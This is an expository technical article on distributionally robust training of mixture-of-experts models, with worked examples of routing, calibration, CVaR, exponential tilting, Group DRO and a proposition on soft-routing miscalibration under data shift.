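# Distributionally robust training of mixture-of-experts models under distribution shift and subgroup stress

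## What are mixture-of-experts models, and how do shift and subgroups make them fail?

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) is a machine-learning model that divides its work among several sub-networks, called experts. For each input, a component called the router computes weights that determine how much each expert contributes to the combined output. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published an early version in 1991. The design is now common in large language models because it lets a model have many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while using only a small share of them on any one input.

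Engineers usually train mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to minimise average error. A model with low average error can still perform very poorly on a rare kind of input, and the low average guarantees little about data that differ from the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) methods are meant to address both problems by minimising the worst expected loss over a set of reweighted versions of the training data, rather than the mean loss. Because an MoE has a router, unlike a single network, applying DRO to it also raises the question of how much the router causes these failures and how much it can help remove them.

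### Experts and the router

Write K for the number of experts, f_k(x) for the output of expert k on input x, and r_k(x) for the weight that the router gives to that expert. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The output of the whole model is

f(x) = Σ_k r_k(x) f_k(x).

*Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for classifiers in which every f_k(x) is a probability, such as the probability that an online comment is toxic.

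Suppose three experts give a comment probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the router's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Soft routing takes the weighted average of all the experts, which is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.68. Hard routing uses only the expert with the largest weight, so the answer is 0.9. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the largest weights and usually rescales those weights to sum to one. With k = 2, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the answer is about 0.73. The same experts and initial weights therefore give predicted probabilities from 0.68 to 0.9, depending on the routing method.

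An input's routing configuration consists of its routing weights and the experts' predictions for it. Under soft routing, very different configurations can produce the same output. If three experts all predict 0.68, the output is 0.68 whatever the weights. The three disagreeing experts in the example above also produce an output of 0.68.

The routing type also affects what each expert learns and how much compute the model needs to run. Hard routing divides the input space into regions, one per expert, and each expert trains only on the examples in its region. With soft routing, every expert trains on every example, but an example has less influence on an expert whose weight for it is small. Soft routing also requires running every expert on every input, which is practical with four small experts but impractical with several hundred large ones.

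### Mixtures at the output and mixtures inside a language model

The same formula covers two rather different machines, and most of the experimental results in this field hold for only one of them.

Wong and colleagues use a small mixture that averages its experts' class probabilities at the output. A shared network (ResNet-18 for images, DistilBERT for text) extracts features from the input, and four linear classifiers, the experts, each compute class probabilities from those features. A two-layer router ends in a softmax, which converts scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model uses these weights to compute the average. The router makes one decision per input, and anyone can compare each expert's prediction with the true label.

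In a language model the mixture sits deep inside. Such models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of blocks, each containing a feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that single network with n parallel ones and sends each token to only k of them. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, write the output of the layer as

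o(x) = Σ_{i ∈ T(x)} F_i(x) FFN_i(x),

where x is now the internal representation of one token, T(x) is the set of k experts with the highest router scores, FFN_i is the i-th feed-forward network, and F_i(x) is the softmax of the scores over the chosen set. The result is a vector that feeds the next layer. An expert of this kind makes no prediction of its own about the next word, so it makes no direct sense to ask whether its probabilities are right. Nor is there a single routing decision to inspect, since a passage of a thousand tokens involves a thousand of them in every MoE layer. A theorem about averaging probabilities therefore does not carry over to language models without further argument, and an improvement in language-model pretraining is weak evidence about small classifiers.

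Many of the largest models now use MoE layers of this type. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts, according to its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026). Its model card lists 104 billion activated parameters and one dense layer, meaning a layer without a choice of experts, out of 93. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* uses 4 of 128 experts per token. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) names Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as another frontier model with MoE layers, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts. If routing makes MoE models unreliable on some inputs, the problem affects many deployed AI systems.

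### Load balancing

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training to become useful. Load balancing is any training method that spreads inputs more evenly. The usual method adds an auxiliary loss, n Σ_i f_i P_i, to the main objective, where n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that reach expert i (here not the expert's output) and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. *Switch Transformers* (2021) popularised this version for routers that choose one expert per token. Perfectly even routing then makes every f_i and P_i equal to 1/n, so the sum is 1/n and the loss is 1. As *ST-MoE* (2022) explains, the factor n keeps that value the same for any number of experts. However, the gradient of the auxiliary loss can conflict with the gradient of the task loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free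 Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids the extra loss by adding a bias b_i to each expert's score before the top-k selection. After every batch, the bias is updated by b_i ← b_i + u · sign(n̄ − n_i), where n_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over experts and u is a small step. This makes overloaded experts slightly harder to select and underused ones slightly easier. The bias affects only selection, and the weights on the selected experts still come from the unbiased scores. *DeepSeek-V4* combines such biases with a slight balance loss within each text sequence. Kimi K3's router also picks its 16 experts by a score plus an expert-specific correction, as *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes, and a newer method called Quantile Balancing derives the allocation from the distribution of router scores.

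Sending each expert a similar number of tokens does not make the experts equally competent. In the models that *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) examined, the auxiliary loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to under 0.4%, but the routing still behaved like random assignment. A router can satisfy the balance term by spreading tokens evenly without regard to their content. In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) describe a related risk in designs that force even use of fixed groups of experts, where the groups train on similar tokens and may learn the same thing. Teng and colleagues worry that an expert gets weaker training on a kind of token when it usually ranks below the best choice for that kind. The loss can then be much higher when the balancing pressure, a shift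 in the data or an ordinary routing error sends such a token to that expert.

### Average loss, subgroups and shift

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), finds the parameters that minimise the mean loss over the training examples. Each example has equal weight, so each group's weight is proportional to its size.

High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the inputs from a large group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the inputs from a small group that makes up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 92%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is 40%. If accuracy on the small group dropped by another 20 points, a gain of just over one point on the large group would keep the overall accuracy the same. Training minimises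 loss rather than the number of errors, but the average loss weights the groups in the same proportions.

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In a subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. If the small group in the example grows from 5% to half of the inputs, overall accuracy falls to 67.5%, even though the model performs exactly as before on each group. In a domain shift, the inputs are of a kind that training did not include, so no reweighting of the training groups can reproduce the new data. Under a subpopulation shift, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. Worst-group accuracy does not give this guarantee under a domain shift.

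Wong and colleagues tested both kinds of shift. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object; they trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth. With average-loss training, their soft-routed MoE reached 94.1% accuracy when tested on photographs and 66.7% when tested on sketches. The backbone had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so photographs were not entirely unfamiliar. For subpopulation shift, they used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The same kind of model scored 91.2% on all comments and 86.6% on those that mention a demographic identity. The latter comments are a hard subset, a part of the test set chosen in advance as ambiguous, shifted or subgroup-related. This subset pools eight identity groups, so accuracy on the worst of them may be lower still.

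Ambiguous inputs are a third source of failure, and they cause a steeper drop in accuracy. CIFAR-10H is a set of small pictures that records how far human annotators agreed on each label. The mixture-of-experts model's accuracy was 92.0% over all pictures and 63.7% over those with low human agreement. A single classifier with the same backbone and no router fell almost as far, from 92.2% to 64.8%. This suggests that most of the drop occurs because the pictures are hard and average-loss training puts little emphasis on them, rather than because of routing.

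An MoE adds another way for a shift to do damage. New data may change how often inputs reach each expert, or how often a given blend of experts occurs, even if the correct answer for every input stays the same. This can also make the model's stated probabilities less reliable without reducing its accuracy, so detecting the problem requires a measure of that reliability.

### Proper losses and calibration

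Classifiers typically learn probabilities from a proper loss. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probability minimizes its expected value. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper. If an event happens 70% of the time and the model predicts q, the expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because its expected value, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, falls as q rises and is smallest at an overconfident q = 1. Cross-entropy, or log loss, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, is also strictly proper.

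Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no question it requires

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every p that the model states: among all comments that receive a toxicity probability of 0.8, 80% should really be toxic. With more than two classes, researchers usually check only the confidence, the probability that the model gives to its top answer. Calibration and accuracy are separate virtues. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every single day is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding about an umbrella.

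Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes miscalibration in one number. To compute it, we sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
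|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.10. This model is overconfident in every bin, by ten percentage points on average. Real models do far worse on difficult data. The average-loss MoE of Wong and colleagues had an ECE of 0.281 on the low-agreement pictures of CIFAR-10H. On the pictures on which people agreed least, its mean confidence stayed near 0.9 while its accuracy was about 0.6.

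Because ECE is also an average, it can miss a problem in a subgroup, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model might make 100 predictions, all with confidence 0.90, and get 76 of 80 right for a majority group (95%) and 14 of 20 right for a minority group (70%). Overall, 90 of the 100 predictions are correct, which matches the stated confidence, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the minority group. If a subpopulation shift makes the two groups equally common, accuracy in the bin drops to 82.5% while the stated confidence stays at 0.90.

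The standard fix after training is temperature scaling, which divides all log-probabilities by one fitted number T, the temperature, and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. With T = 2, a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 softens to 0.75 against 0.25, while a T below 1 sharpens predictions. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The method takes very little computation and works well when overconfidence is roughly uniform, but it can't correct the bin just described. Fitting T to those hundred predictions gives T = 1, which changes nothing. Any other value would bring the confidence closer to the truth for one group but move it further away for the other.

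## How does worst-case training reweight examples?

Unlike temperature scaling, worst-case training acts while the model is learning. It changes how much each example counts toward the loss. At each step, an imaginary opponent, called the adversary, chooses the weights that make the model's weighted loss as large as possible within set limits, and the training step then lowers that loss.

### The min-max problem

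Take n training examples and write L_i(θ) for the loss on example i of a model with parameters θ. The adversary picks weights q_1, …, q_n that are non-negative and sum to one. Distributionally robust optimization solves

min_θ max_{q ∈ Q} Σ_i q_i L_i(θ),

where Q is the set of weightings that the adversary may use. If Q contains only the uniform weights 1/n, this is average-loss training. If Q contains every possible weighting, the adversary puts everything on the single worst example, and training minimises the maximum loss, which is usually far too pessimistic. The methods below differ mainly in how they draw Q between these extremes.

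In practice, a training step is much like an ordinary one. The program computes the losses, finds the worst-case weights for them, and updates the parameters using the weighted average of the examples' gradients. It can treat the weights as fixed during the update because, when the worst-case weights are unique, this average is exactly the gradient of the maximum weighted loss (Danskin's theorem). The program then recomputes the losses and weights for the next step.

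Finding the right weights once and keeping them would take less computation than updating them throughout training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show that if the loss is convex in the parameters, then under mild conditions some fixed weighting has the robust solution among its minimisers. Such a weighting may not exist for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In their counterexample, which has one parameter and two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable fixed weights exist, finding them requires solving the robust problem first.

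The same batch of four examples illustrates all the methods. Their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, with a mean of 0.70. If the loss is cross-entropy, the model gave the correct labels probabilities of about 0.90, 0.82, 0.61 and 0.14, so it is right on the first three and badly wrong on the fourth.

### Capping the weights: CVaR

The simplest restriction caps each example's weight at Γ times its ordinary weight, so that q_i ≤ Γ/n. The adversary then maximizes the weighted loss by giving the worst example as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, until the weights sum to one. The result is the mean loss over the worst 1/Γ of the examples, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With Γ = 2, the cap is 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the CVaR over the worst half of the batch is 1.25. When the cap does not divide evenly into one, the last example to receive weight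 gets the remainder. With Γ = 3, the hardest example receives 0.75 and the next 0.25, and the CVaR is 1.625.

CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to minimise it for investment portfolios, and noted that the method would also work outside finance. It rests on the formula

CVaR = min_t { t + (Γ/n) Σ_i max(L_i − t, 0) },

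in which t is a loss threshold. On the batch with Γ = 2, a threshold of 0 gives 1.40, a threshold of 1 gives 1.50, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the minimum, 1.25. The formula replaces the inner maximisation with a second minimisation, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust θ and t together. The best threshold also marks where the tail begins, a quantity that finance calls value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions that include finite samples, which is the case that matters for a training set.

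The cap is attractive for machine learning because it protects groups nobody has labelled. If a subgroup makes up at least 1/Γ of the data, spreading all the weight evenly over its members stays within the cap, so the subgroup's mean loss cannot exceed the CVaR. In the batch, no pair of examples has a mean loss above 1.25.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used the same idea with a different set of allowed weights. They were concerned with services, such as speech recognition, that work badly for minorities and do not record who belongs to one. Users who get poor results leave, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the retrained model serves those who remain even worse. Their adversary may use any weights whose chi-square divergence from uniform, the mean of (n q_i − 1)², stays below a radius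 r. They proved that r = (1/α − 1)² is enough to bound the loss of every group when the smallest has a share of α. For α = 1/2, the radius is 1 and the worst-case loss on the batch is 1.46. This bound is looser than CVaR's 1.25, but Hashimoto and colleagues found the chi-square set easy to optimise and better in practice than the other divergences they tried.

Their main test was an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets with varying proportions of the two dialects, had 1,000 crowdworkers type tweets with help from one of the models, and used their survey answers to simulate which users would stay over time. Robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority. Because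 the feedback loop was simulated, this is evidence about the mechanism more than about a live service.

As Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, protecting groups without group labels has a drawback, because an adversary that uses only losses cannot distinguish a neglected minority from corrupted examples. If the fourth example in the batch is mislabeled, half the training signal under CVaR comes from that error.

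The other practical difficulty is scale, because finding the worst-case weights exactly requires the losses on the whole training set, whereas neural networks train on small random batches. Computing the robust loss batch by batch underestimates it on average, because a small batch often misses the worst examples. For example, if the four losses are the entire data set and two are drawn at random with replacement, the CVaR over the worst half of the pair is the larger loss. Its average over all possible draws is 1.075, while the true CVaR is 1.25.

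*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that this bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size. A smaller tail requires a larger batch for the same accuracy. In experiments training linear classifiers on digits and on ImageNet, the batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that go through all the data at every step, and the bias was negligible with batches of about 10. These results are encouraging, but the guarantees assume a convex loss, and a deep network's loss is not convex.

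### Pricing the distortion: the exponential tilt

A cap produces abrupt weights. Half the batch gets nothing, and a small change in the losses can move an example from full weight to none. Wong and colleagues decided against training on CVaR for this reason, since its gradient comes from only a few examples per batch. The alternative is to let the adversary use any weights but charge it for departing from uniform ones. The usual charge is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

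KL(q‖u) = Σ_i q_i log(n q_i),

where u stands for the uniform weights. It is zero when q is uniform and reaches log n when one example has all the weight. The adversary now maximises

Σ_i q_i L_i − (1/η) KL(q‖u),

and a larger η makes distortion cheaper.

The solution takes two lines. Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero, with a constant λ to keep the sum of the weights at one, gives L_i − (1/η)(log(n q_i) + 1) − λ = 0. Solving for q_i gives weights proportional to exp(ηL_i), that is

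q_i = exp(ηL_i) / Σ_j exp(ηL_j).

This is the exponential tilt. Putting these weights back into the adversary's objective cancels the weighted losses and leaves

ρ_η = (1/η) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ηL_i) ),

which is the entropic risk.

With η = 2, the four exponentials in the batch are 1.22, 1.49, 2.72 and 54.60. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.91. The entropic risk is 1.35, which is the highest score the adversary can get with any weighting. Putting all the weight on the hardest example scores 2.0 − (log 4)/2 = 1.31, the CVaR weights score 0.90 and uniform weights score 0.70.

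The tilt-weighted mean of the losses is 1.85, which exceeds the entropic risk by the penalty on the adversary, KL(q‖u)/η = 0.99/2, or about 0.49. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same weights, but they are different training objectives. Minimising the tilt-weighted mean correctly requires differentiating through the weights as well as the losses.

The ratio between two examples' weights is exp(η(L_i − L_j)), so the weights depend only on differences in loss. The hardest example here has a loss 1.5 above the next, so at η = 2 it gets e³, or about 20, times as much weight. At η = 0.5 the weights are 0.17, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.44, and the entropic risk is 0.86. At η = 10 nearly all the weight falls on the hardest example. The entropic risk approaches the mean loss as η goes to zero and the maximum loss as η goes to infinity. For small η it is approximately the mean loss plus η/2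 times the variance of the losses, so a weak tilt penalizes unequal performance. The same η has a mild effect when the losses are similar and a severe one when they are spread out, so its effect can change during training as the spread changes.

A second derivation gives the same weights. Suppose the adversary must raise the weighted loss to a given target and, among all weightings that do so, must choose the one closest to uniform in relative entropy. The solution is again an exponential tilt, with η determined by the target. Wong and colleagues prefer this derivation because it describes the tilt as the least distorted weighting that reaches a given level of stress. On the batch, a target of 1.85 again gives η = 2.

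*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) traces entropic risk to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972, and statisticians have long used tilting to simulate rare events. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, argued that the field had neglected entropic risk and studied it as a general replacement for the average loss. In the cases they tried, their solvers took at most two to three times as long as average-loss training. They also allowed negative values of η, which give harder examples less weight. With η = −2, the hardest example in the batch gets a weight of about 0.01, and the easiest gets 0.44. This is sensible if the hard example is a labelling error and harmful if it represents a minority, but the losses alone are not enough to determine which it is.

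### Using known groups: Group DRO

Group labels supply some of the missing information. In Group DRO, the adversary may not touch individual examples. It chooses weights over m predefined groups, and within a group every example counts equally. The set Q then consists of all mixtures of the groups. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, and the problem becomes

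min_θ max_g (mean loss in group g).

Suppose the first and fourth examples in the batch belong to group A and the other two to group B. The group means are 1.05 and 0.35, so the worst-group loss is 1.05. This is lower than the CVaR of 1.25 because the adversary must weight the easy example in group A as heavily as the hard one. The two values would be equal if the two hardest examples formed a group. CVaR over the worst half is in effect Group DRO with the least favourable split of the batch into equal halves.

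| Method | Weight on loss 0.1 | On 0.2 | On 0.5 | On 2.0 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO, groups A and B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| CVaR, Γ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Chi-square set, r = 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Exponential tilt, η = 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.85 |

The third example, which is moderately hard, gets half the weight under CVaR and none under Group DRO. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the user sets each method's strength.

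Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, as Sagawa and colleagues observed with an earlier algorithm. Theirs keeps a running weight q_g for each group, starting from equal weights, and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a group g at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(s × loss), where s is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the group weights to sum to one.
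4. Take a gradient step on the example, with its gradient multiplied by q_g.

The multiplication in the second operation accumulates over steps. In a simplified version that updates both groups at every step with their mean losses, with s = 1 and constant losses, group A's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.67 after one step, 0.80 after two and 0.97 after five. After T steps the weights are proportional to exp(sT × group loss), an exponential tilt over groups that strengthens with each step. In real training the losses change. As group A gains weight, the model improves on it, and the weights stop drifting once no group is persistently worse than the rest. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error of the averaged solution falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The extra bookkeeping changed the running time by less than 5%.

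Group DRO can protect a very small group without letting the adversary concentrate on an arbitrary set of examples of the same size. To cover a group with 1% of the data, CVaR needs Γ = 100, which lets the adversary put all its weight on whichever 1% has the highest loss, including mislabelled examples. Group DRO gives a 1% group the same standing as a 50% group, but it needs group labels, though only during training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this requirement hinders practical use because manual annotation is often infeasible and automatic tools struggle when group sizes are very unequal. They also found that having too few minority examples in the validation data made it hard to tune the methods reliably.

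### A bound on the test loss, and its limits

The entropic risk comes with a guarantee about data that differ from the training data. By construction it is the largest value of (weighted loss) − KL/η over all weightings, so no particular weighting can exceed it. The same holds for whole distributions, a fact known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Rearranging it gives, for any test distribution,

test loss ≤ ρ_η + (1/η) KL(test‖training),

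where ρ_η is now the entropic risk over the training distribution. Wong and colleagues use this bound to justify training on the tilt-weighted mean, which is never smaller than ρ_η and so gives a valid but looser bound.

Suppose the four examples stand for four equally common kinds of input, and that after deployment the hardest kind grows from a quarter of the data to a half, while the others shrink to a sixth each. The relative entropy of this shift is 0.144, and the new mean loss is 1.13. The bound is 1.35 + 0.07, or about 1.43, with η = 2, and 0.86 + 0.29, or 1.15, with η = 0.5. Raising η increases the first term but reduces the second, which grows with the shift, so larger values of η suit larger shifts. The best choice therefore depends on a shift that the engineer usually can't measure before deployment.

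A bound of this kind also covers shifts within a cap. If a distribution weights no kind of input more than Γ times as heavily as before, its relative entropy is at most log Γ. The CVaR is therefore at most ρ_η + (log Γ)/η, which is 1.70 for Γ = 2 and η = 2. The true value is 1.25, so the bound is loose and the entropic risk is a smooth but rough substitute for CVaR.

The guarantee does not extend to domain shifts, because a single kind of input that never occurs in training makes the relative entropy, and so the bound, infinite. The same applies to new pairings of input and label. If a phrase was always toxic in the training data and is always harmless in use, no weighting of the old examples can represent the change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) make this point about all ambiguity sets based on such divergences in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical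 Ambiguity Sets*. They also note that Group DRO assumes the distribution within each group stays the same, which is doubtful for a minority group with few training examples. Their method lets the adversary change the group proportions and also move each example a limited distance in the network's internal feature space, with larger moves allowed in smaller groups. This covers some unseen inputs, provided that a short distance in feature space corresponds to a plausible change in the input.

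The guarantee also concerns the true training distribution, but training uses only a sample from it. This gap is serious because entropic risk averages exponentials of the losses, so a few rare, large losses dominate the result. If the sample had missed the fourth example, the estimated entropic risk at η = 2 would have been 0.30 instead of 1.35. A large network can also make the estimate too low by memorising its training set, which drives every training loss towards zero and leaves the adversary no high-loss examples to upweight.

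Finally, a finite bound can still permit bad performance. Assigning 50% probability to each answer on every yes-or-no question gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and both bounds in the example are well above that. The guarantee is mainly a reason to prefer one training objective over another, and it seldom shows that a particular model is safe to use.

### Focal loss

Stressing hard examples doesn't require an adversary. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, faced a detector that examines around 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy location contributes a small loss, but together they swamp the few that contain objects. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer:

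FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for them, the loss at p = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than before, while for p below 0.5 it shrinks by a factor of four at most.

With γ = 2, the factors on the batch are about 0.01, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.75. The hardest example then accounts for 95% of the total loss, up from 71% under plain cross-entropy, which is similar to the emphasis from a fairly strong tilt. However, the mean focal loss is 0.40, below the ordinary mean of 0.70. A worst case over any set that includes uniform weights is at least the mean, so focal loss as it stands is not such a worst case. Each factor depends only on its own example, and the factors do not sum to a fixed total that an adversary could redistribute. Wong and colleagues therefore separate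 focal loss from the distributionally robust methods, and it gives no bound on the loss under a shift.

Focal loss and worst-case training have a similar effect on predicted probabilities. If an event happens 70% of the time and the model can't tell the cases apart, the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is about 0.58, so focal loss is not strictly proper. Cross-entropy is proper, but its entropic risk with η = 2 is smallest at about 0.57. This is because the adversary shifts weight towards the 30% of cases in which the event did not happen, and 0.57 is the correct probability in the reweighted data. Group DRO avoids this if the groups depend only on the inputs, but not if they are defined partly by the label, as they are in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Reweighting by loss thus pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model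 but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

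## Why can a mixture of calibrated experts become miscalibrated when the data shift?

Engineers can apply worst-case training to any classifier, but the specific reason to apply it to a mixture of experts comes from a theory of routing and calibration that Wong and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026. Consider a model that contains a reliable mathematics expert and a reliable history expert. According to the theory, when its questions change from mostly history to mostly mathematics, the model stays reliable under hard routing, within limits, but can become unreliable under soft routing.

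The theory assumes that every expert is calibrated on its own share of the training data. Real experts rarely are, but under this assumption any miscalibration must come from how the model combines the experts. The outcome Y is always 1 or 0, as with toxic and non-toxic comments.

### Hard routing

Under hard routing, the router picks one expert, h(x), and the model outputs that expert's probability. Calibration then depends only on the pair

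S_hard(x) = (h(x), f_{h(x)}(x)),

which consists of the chosen expert and the probability it gives. Calibrated experts satisfy P(Y = 1 | S_hard = (k, p)) = p for every expert k and every probability p.

Suppose expert 1 handles 70% of comments and expert 2 handles 30%, and that 80% of the comments to which each expert gives a 0.8 probability of being toxic are in fact toxic. If the shares change to 20% and 80%, then 80% of all comments given a probability of 0.8 are still toxic, because the rate is the same for both experts.

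More generally, a hard-routed mixture of calibrated experts stays calibrated under any shift that leaves P(Y | S_hard) unchanged. The shift may change how often the router picks each expert and how often each expert outputs each probability. It may also change which inputs produce a given pair of expert and probability, as long as the event rate for that pair stays the same.

### Calibrated experts under soft routing

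With soft routing, several experts share each input, so no expert has a region of its own. Wong and colleagues instead count each input in proportion to the expert's routing weight. Expert k is calibrated on this weighted view if

E[r_k(X) (Y − f_k(X)) | f_k(X) = p] = 0

for every p. An input on which the expert has a weight of 0.8 counts four times as much as one on which it has 0.2.

This condition guarantees little about the mixture. Averaging it over p and summing over the experts gives E[Y − f(X)] = 0, so the mixture's average probability matches the overall rate of the event. But calibration requires more than matching averages, because among cases the mixture gives the same probability, the event must occur at that rate.

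A mixture of calibrated experts can be miscalibrated even before the data shift. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two experts each use a separate clue that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each expert predicts 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. When both predict 0.8, an equally weighted mixture also predicts 0.8, but the event is about 94% likely because two independent clues point to it.

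This underconfidence is a general property of averaged forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that averaging calibrated forecasts with fixed weights produces underconfidence equal to twice their expected disagreement. In the example, this disagreement (the mean squared distance between the experts' probabilities and their average) is 0.029. If the mixture's probabilities were correct, its average Brier score would be 0.189. The actual score is 0.131, which is better by 0.058, or twice the disagreement.

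Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found the same effect in ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. An ensemble's confidence in its top answer cannot exceed the average confidence of its members in their own top answers. If mean confidence matched accuracy for the ensemble and for every member, the ensemble could not be more accurate than its average member. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so calibrated members tend to produce an underconfident ensemble. Wu and Gales confirmed this for three types of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after calibrating each ensemble's members by temperature scaling.

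### Proposition 4.1

Let S be the routing configuration of an input, and let m(s) be the rate of the event among training inputs with configuration s. The configuration determines the output f(X), but many configurations give the same output. Calibration at p requires only that m(S) averages p over the configurations with output p. If the event has rate p + δ in one of these configurations and p − δ in another, the errors cancel as long as the two configurations are equally common.

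Now suppose the data shift. Let a(s) be the factor by which configuration s becomes more or less common, and suppose that the rate of the event within each configuration stays the same. Proposition 4.1 gives the calibration error after the shift, at every p that still occurs:

E_test[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p] = E_train[a(S) (m(S) − p) | f(X) = p] / E_train[a(S) | f(X) = p].

It also states that the mixture stays calibrated under every such shift if and only if m(S) = f(X) with probability one. This means each configuration must be right by itself, not just when its errors cancel with those of other configurations.

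The shift leaves m(s) unchanged and multiplies the share of each configuration by a(s), so the right-hand side is the average of m(S) − p under the new shares, with the denominator rescaling them to sum to one. If m(S) = f(X) everywhere, every term is zero under any shift. For the converse, suppose that m(S) > f(X) on a set B of configurations with positive probability. A shift that keeps only the configurations in B has a = 1/P(B) inside B and 0 outside. In every remaining configuration, the event happens more often than the model predicts, so the errors cannot cancel and calibration fails. If m(S) < f(X) instead, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

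When the mixture is calibrated on the training data, the numerator is the covariance between a(S) and m(S) among inputs with output p. A shift therefore miscalibrates the mixture if, among these inputs, it favours configurations with high event rates over those with low ones, or the reverse. A shift of any size leaves the mixture calibrated if it is uncorrelated with the event rates at each p.

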